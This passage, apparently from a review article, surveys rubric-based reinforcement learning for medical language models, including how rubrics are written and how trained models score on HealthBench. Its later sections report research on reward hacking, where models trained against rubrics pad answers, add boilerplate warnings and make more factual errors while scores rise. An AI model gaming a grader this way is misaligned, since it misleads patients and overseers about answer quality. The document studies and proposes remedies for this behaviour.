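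GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that explained the physicians' preference. One physician flagged criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. Each question needed three choices between answers and an average of 2.7 rubric reviews, so if the recorded hours cover everything, the physicians spent about a minute on each choice or review. That is enough time to spot a wrong dose, but perhaps not to think of a danger that both answers and the draft rubric had missed.

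The team looked for patterns in the finished rubrics so that it could cover more questions without needing more physician time for each one. It sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then grouped similar criteria within each category. Physicians helped condense the groups into 119 general principles. One principle for problems that might be urgent is to explain calmly how serious the problem could be, then list the next steps in order.

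GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, retrieves about 23 principles on average and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. The team used this method to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions.

The table shows how a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored before and after training. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
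|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Criteria from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Criteria from the principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, went from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. This was slightly above the 31.6% of OpenAI's o3.

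Criteria from the principles matched or beat the physicians' corrected criteria on HealthBench but did worse on both LLMEval-Med measures in the table. This may be because three of the four categories (urgency, uncertainty and expertise) closely resemble HealthBench themes, so the principles may suit that benchmark better than medicine in general.

Adding questions helped on every measure in the table. In another test, Lyu and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of questions from 1,000 to 20,000. Training on more questions worked better than making more passes over the same ones, although the gains shrank after 5,000 questions. This supports using decent rubrics for many questions rather than excellent rubrics for a few.

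### Health-SCORE's 29 general criteria

*Health-SCORE*, from the health company Optum, reuses physician-written criteria. Its team grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's 477 health data tasks and reduced them to 29 general ones. For example, criteria against inventing a lab result and against changing a patient's details became a single rule against making up clinical information.

A model picks the criteria that apply to each question, about 11.5 on average. The reward is the number of good features minus the number of faults, divided by the number of criteria picked, so a missed emergency counts as much as poor formatting.

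A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.345 on held-out health data tasks when the method selected only the relevant criteria, and 0.051 when it used all 29. It scored 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question.

The paper describes results with the 29 criteria as competitive with those from the physicians' original criteria. The whole process took several weeks, and two experts checked a sample of the groupings. HealthBench took 11 months and 262 physicians, but the method depends on the criteria those physicians wrote, so the several weeks don't include most of the work.

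The team also seems to have drawn its general criteria from both the training conversations and the held-out test conversations. The experts checked 500 groupings, which the paper says was 10% of the total, so there were about 5,000 groupings. That is about the number of criteria in all 477 conversations together. Including the test conversations probably gave only a small advantage on the test, since the 29 general criteria contain no answers to particular questions.

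As a check, the team used o3 as a second grader for answers that GPT-5 wrote with and without the general criteria in its prompt. On context awareness, for example, the criteria raised the score from 0.225 to 0.497 when GPT-4.1 graded and from 0.223 to 0.491 when o3 did. But the team hadn't trained GPT-5 on a grader's scores, so the check doesn't show whether the trained Qwen models had learned to write answers that score well with one grader in particular.

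A test on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and criteria, is more convincing. Models of both sizes did best on it after training with the general criteria. This suggests that some of what the models learned carries over to rubrics by other experts.

### Baichuan's medical models

Baichuan has published unusually detailed accounts of using rubric rewards to train models that anyone can download. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes one with 32 billion parameters. The company's first model-written criteria were too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case, so clinicians defined what to assess, chose among the drafted criteria and weighted them from −10 to +10. Models then expanded this set, and the company trained a separate model to write rubrics on demand.

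That rubric writer also produces new criteria during simulated consultations, in which the medical model questions an artificial patient. The criteria depend on the conversation so far, including the patient's latest reply, so no physician could write them fast enough.

The team tested the rubric writer by comparing its criteria with those that experts had selected for 100 cases, and reported 92.7% consistency. GPT-4.1 made the comparison and counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same aspect of the answer. By that standard, "gives the maximum daily dose" and "mentions the dose" could match, so the figure is weak evidence that the details were right.

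Baichuan's grader also often reversed its verdicts on negative criteria, a mistake that HealthBench's prompt is meant to prevent, so the company wrote separate prompts for positive and negative criteria. In training, such a reversal is worse than a scoring error because it rewards the model for the fault the criterion describes.

Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, and the company said that only GPT-5 had scored higher, at 46.2. Its successor, Baichuan-M3, reached 44.4 in early 2026. M3's training also includes a reward from a fact checker, because rubric training had encouraged M2 to add rarer details that were more likely to be wrong.

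Other developers have used similar methods. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) introduces Shanzhi-M1, a medical version of Qwen3-32B, and says that none of its training data came from HealthBench.

### Criteria from physicians, models or both

In the study of clinical notes, a physician's rubric cost about $29.50 and a model's about $0.02, while the corrected drafts in ClinAlign cost $2.16 each. For a training set the size of RaR-Medicine, rubrics would cost about $595,000 from physicians, $43,500 as corrected drafts and $400 from a model. Much of the gap between physicians' rubrics and corrected drafts comes from pay, which was about $98 an hour in the study of clinical notes and $24 in ClinAlign. Correcting a draft took a little less than a third as long as writing a rubric (5.4 minutes against 18).

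Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which they had the physicians' own criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the training used | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Overall mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
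| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria had an advantage in this test because the same group of physicians had written the criteria for the 1,000 test questions. Model-written criteria still did at least as well when the model had a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference between the two isn't reliable, because what appears to be the same training set-up, with criteria by OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

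The model-written criteria still drew on physicians' work, since clinicians had approved many of HealthBench's reference answers. When written without those answers, o3-mini's criteria led to a score of 32.4% and GPT-4o's to 34.2%. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpassed comparison with a reference answer, but the table shows a lead of only 0.3 points. Some of what a rubric adds may therefore be medical knowledge that a good reference answer could also supply.

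Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have trouble predicting which mistakes matter, because this takes clinical experience. That fits the Oxford team's finding that even physician-written rubrics miss most planted errors. If Gunjal and colleagues are right, physicians might use their time better by writing penalties than by listing desirable content, which models already do fairly well.

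In ClinAlign, training on GPT-5.1's uncorrected draft criteria raised the small model's score on HealthBench Hard by 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 for the corrected criteria. On the full benchmark the gains were 6.3 and 10.4 points, so the corrections mattered more there. The drafts also relied partly on physicians' judgment, because GPT-5.1 had information about which answer the physicians preferred. Lyu and colleagues say that the corrections made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, yet the model trained on the drafts scored higher on safety and ethics (85.3 against 81.7). Without margins of error, it's hard to say whether these differences are real.

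Models can also check each other's criteria, which is how *ConRub-Med* (2026) builds consensus rubrics. Two experts both rated 99.3% of these criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those written by a single model. A small model trained on the consensus rubrics averaged 38.98 on HealthBench Hard, higher than the much larger ClinAlign model. But experts who rate criteria one at a time can't tell whether any are missing.

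In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested whether satisfying a model's criteria also satisfies a physician's. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions until each answer met every criterion written by another model. Then they counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answer met that the original had not.

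With criteria written by Claude Opus 5, the edits fixed a net 11% of the physicians' unmet criteria. Criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no significant gain. But when the researchers made answers fail the model-written criteria, those answers also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written criteria can therefore detect that an answer has become worse, but they are a poor guide to improving one that is already good.

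This seems to conflict with the success of model-written criteria in training. Qwen2.5-7B may have been weak enough to gain from advice that any competent model could give, such as saying when to see a doctor. GPT-5.6 Terra already does those things, and it may still miss only what the physicians alone thought of. If that's right, physicians' criteria should become more valuable as models improve. The evidence is indirect, because Skalnes and colleagues edited answers and didn't train a model. Edits to satisfy the physicians' criteria also barely raised scores on the models' criteria, so some of the unmet criteria in both sets may be personal preferences.

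### Training and testing on the same kind of rubric

Several projects train a model on part of HealthBench and test it on the rest. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 randomly chosen conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has Qwen3-32B grade its own answers while training on HealthBench's easier questions. The trained model scored higher than o3 on HealthBench Hard.

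These tests use new questions, so the models can't have memorised the criteria. But the physicians who wrote the training and test criteria followed the same instructions and shared ideas of what a good answer includes. A model can learn that these criteria usually reward asking about missing details, listing warning signs and advising the user to see a clinician. Some of that is good medicine, but the score doesn't measure whether physicians who prefer short answers would rate the model as highly.

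Using the same grader for training and testing adds another problem. In the main medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the training questions and criteria didn't come from HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the test. If GPT-4o-mini tends to accept a vague sentence as a safety warning, training will make such sentences more common, and it will give them points on the test. In *Judging the Judges*, the model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts lost its lead under a different grader, so the effect can be large enough to matter.

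ClinAlign separated training from testing more fully. Its questions came from real users, its own physicians worked on the criteria, and Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards. But Lyu and colleagues chose that grader partly because it matched GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 HealthBench verdicts, so it probably shares some of GPT-4.1's grading tendencies. Baichuan also used part of HealthBench to check the effect of a training reward for shorter answers. Neither project trained on HealthBench's criteria, but both used the benchmark to make or check training decisions.

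Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, well above the 34.2 that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra before adjusting for length. M3 probably doesn't have more medical knowledge than Astra. More plausibly, rubric training led it to use more of its knowledge in the kind of answer that HealthBench rewards. This may help patients if the model now asks which heart tablets someone takes before recommending ibuprofen. But the same score could come from sentences that earn points from the grader and tell the patient nothing useful.

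## What training against a rubric does to the answers

Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. A grader can therefore be good enough for comparing models but too unreliable for training them. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a benchmark average, but in training a single mistake can decide which of a handful of answers the model learns from.

### Random mistakes and consistent bias

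Suppose a grader wrongly credits an unmet criterion 20% of the time, independently for each answer. If none of eight sampled answers meets the criterion, the chance that the grader rejects all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the chance that it wrongly credits at least one is about 83%.

In the insulin example, instructions on safety monitoring are worth 7 of 22 points. Suppose eight equally good answers all omit them, but the grader mistakenly gives one answer credit. That answer's reward is 0.32 higher than the others' and 0.28 above the group's average, so training makes it more likely even though it is no better than the rest.

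Random mistakes like this mainly slow training. The grader wrongly gives credit to different answers each time, and those answers have nothing in common for the model to learn. Answers that contain the instructions still get credit more often, so the model should eventually learn to include them.

A consistent bias does more damage. Suppose the grader always accepts "keep a close eye on your health" as safety monitoring, and 20% of the answers contain that sentence. The false-credit rate again starts at 20%, but now the model can learn to include the sentence that earns the credit. As it does, the rate can climb towards 100% without any change in the grader. A meta-evaluation on answers from before training wouldn't reveal this.

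*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Reward hacking usually means raising a reward without doing the task better. The paper defines it as training that increasingly pushes a model toward answers the grader's bias favors.

### More complete but less accurate answers

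In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how training against a rubric changes a model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, a collection whose criteria come from models, not physicians. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, supplied them in another. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

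The two training graders differed much more in training than an ordinary meta-evaluation would have suggested. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, their macro F1 scores were fairly similar, at 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

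The better grader still didn't prevent a loss of accuracy. The panel rated answers to 500 questions from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, this time without seeing the rubrics. Each rating ran from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
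| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual scale, a score of 5 meant one or two wrong claims and a 3 meant three or four, so the drop corresponds to very roughly one more wrong claim per answer. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

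Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers to the same question that met more of the criteria about what to include also contained more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. This suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers were longer. The additional errors still matter, because a wrong dose is as dangerous to a patient in a long answer as in a short one.

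The factual ratings come from models, and no physician rated these answers. The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have strengthened their preference for the original. But the ratings from all three models showed the same tradeoff between completeness and accuracy.

The trade-off was smaller on HealthBench questions, where completeness rose by 0.84, factual correctness fell by 0.42 and the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's larger share of penalties. That difference can't easily explain the ratings, because the model hadn't trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges didn't see them.

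### When the scores diverged

Researchers knew about this pattern before they used rubrics for training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a reward model that predicted human preferences. Past a certain point, further training lowered the models' scores from a more reliable reward model.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same with medical rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to HealthBench Hard. Both graders' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness could explain a constant gap between the scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

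*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much earlier and larger decline in Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's medical questions. The model's HealthBench score on question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the 34 consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a separate set of runs, most of the fall on the consensus criteria came within the first 50 training steps.

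| Training run | Independent measure | Best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weaker grader | HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1 | 29.3 at step 200 | 27.7 at step 450 |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stronger grader | HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1 | 31.9 at step 350 | 31.6 at step 450 |
| Yang and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2 around step 240 | 28.2 on average over steps 400 to 600 |
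| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Consensus criteria, marked by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 before training | 35.9 at step 50, 23.8 at the end |

Developers can't use this table to choose a safe number of training steps, because the projects used different amounts of data per step and measured different things. The last row also depends on how one model applied general criteria, which physicians often disagree on. The fall was smaller when measured with a grader from the same model family as the training grader.

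### Ways to earn points without a better answer

Longer answers are the best-documented effect of training against a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's answers were about four times as long as the original model's. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

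The same researchers tested why writing more pays. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 |

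An answer could gain about 6 points if it named one more condition but dropped the advice to call an ambulance. The edits show that the reward does little to discourage recommending unnecessary tests or leaving out advice, but they don't show how often trained models do either.

Adding stock warnings and referrals is another likely way that training raises rubric scores. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any criterion type, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. These two results suggest, but don't establish, that many of the warnings are boilerplate. Yang and colleagues observed that answers became more uniform and template-like late in training, but that observation wasn't specific to warnings.

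Some errors don't lower the score because no criterion penalises them. In RubricHub, criteria about correctness or things to avoid carry only 8.6% of the weight. The drop in factual ratings shows that accuracy can decline when a model is trained on such a reward. The planted errors in *When Rubrics Fail* are weaker evidence of this because the Oxford team didn't train a model on the scores.

Models can also earn credit when the grader misreads their answers. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 false credits from their medical and science runs. In 36% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that warned about low blood sugar but left out the required advice on treating it. In 35% it inferred something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of what the criterion required. The weaker grader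 made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

### Remedies during training

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a rule against errors or padding, which seems like the easiest solution, with several alternatives on RubricHub's medical questions. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each trained model's answers were better than those of the original model, Qwen2.5-7B. The original's answers averaged 2,432 characters and had 22.6% coverage, which is the weighted share of the rubric that they met.

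| Reward used in training | Preferred to original, RubricHub | Preferred to original, HealthBench | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric score | 3.1% | 7.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 18.5% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| Heavier penalties | 8.5% | 6.3% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| New criteria at every step | 10.6% | 22.1% | 38.7% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 65.4% | 71.6% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
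| Sentence-by-sentence check | 68.0% | 74.1% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped on RubricHub, presumably because a model could still make up the lost points on other criteria. Criteria renewed at every step helped a little more, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the original model most of the time. The standard reward's very low figures may partly reflect unfinished answers, since 9,195 characters is close to the 2,000-token training limit.

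The sentence-by-sentence check, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, worked best. A grader decides whether each sentence is factually correct and whether it contributes to the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion share its credit, so repetition earns less. The share of sentences that are both correct and necessary is the answer's precision, and the basic version of the reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

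An answer with 80% coverage and 25% precision scores 0.38, while one with 60% for both scores 0.60. Adding text therefore stops raising the score once too much of it is wrong or unnecessary.

Training with this check gave 3.2 points less coverage than training with the standard reward. A version that gave coverage more weight lost no coverage but had lower precision. The check also requires extra grading for every answer, and the grader relies on its own knowledge to check facts, so it can reward a false claim that it judges to be true. The check counts warnings about dangers that the rubric doesn't mention as unnecessary, so training may remove them from answers.

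In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, limiting length alone made answers 42% shorter but raised their score on the consensus criteria only slightly, from 26.0 with the standard reward to 27.1. A penalty for moving too far from the original model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five parts, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a part only if it meets all of that part's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The consensus score rose to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and the question-specific score rose to 35.0. Giving each answer a single overall mark based on the whole rubric worked about as well, which fits the earlier result by Gunjal and colleagues.

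Training on example answers did better on the consensus criteria, with a score of 66.3, although this kind of imitation had worked badly in ClinAlign. But the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no extra grading. They left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, and graded all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on HealthBench Hard late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Its best score hardly changed (31.2% against 31.5%), so the method mostly helps when training runs too long.

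Using several graders could help more, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each give false credit 20% of the time, independently. Requiring all three to agree lowers the chance of at least one false credit among eight answers from 83% with one grader to about 6%. A majority vote lowers it only to about 58%. Requiring agreement would also deny credit to some good answers, and grading would cost about three times as much. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B make similar mistakes, which suggests that real graders' errors are far from independent. None of these four medical experiments used several graders to supply the reward.

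### How manageable the problem is

There is a good case that developers can control the problem. Both models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained finished with higher HealthBench scores than they started with, despite the later decline. With the stronger grader, the score fell only 0.3 points from its peak. The sentence-by-sentence check produced answers that GPT-5.4 usually preferred to the original model's. Not every rubric causes a decline, either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a standard rubric reward improved the independent score for writing tasks by 16 points.

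The problem may also be smaller with physician-written criteria than the medical results suggest. All four experiments trained Qwen models on RubricHub, whose criteria give penalties far less weight than HealthBench's do. But the problem also occurred in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with the weaker grader on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose about as much as it had with the small model.

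Developers can also use a stronger grader to check saved versions of the model and stop training before the answers get worse. Yang and colleagues used Claude for these checks. It cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, which is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for grading every training answer. Developers could also keep some criteria out of training and use them to detect decline, since Skalnes and colleagues found that model-written rubrics work better for detecting decline than for guiding improvement.

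Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check measures how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The gap between the model's behavior with and without the rubric narrows as training succeeds. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the gap was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's rubric score peaked. A developer can use the check only to see when the model has stopped learning the rubric, not to detect false claims that the rubric ignores.

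Fresh physician review could detect those claims, but none of the four experiments used it during training. A small check might be affordable. If physicians compared 100 pairs of answers at 10 minutes per pair, the work would take about 17 hours and cost roughly $400 to $1,600 at the pay rates in ClinAlign and the study of clinical notes. If they preferred the original model in 78 of the 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the result would be clear enough to justify going back to an earlier version.
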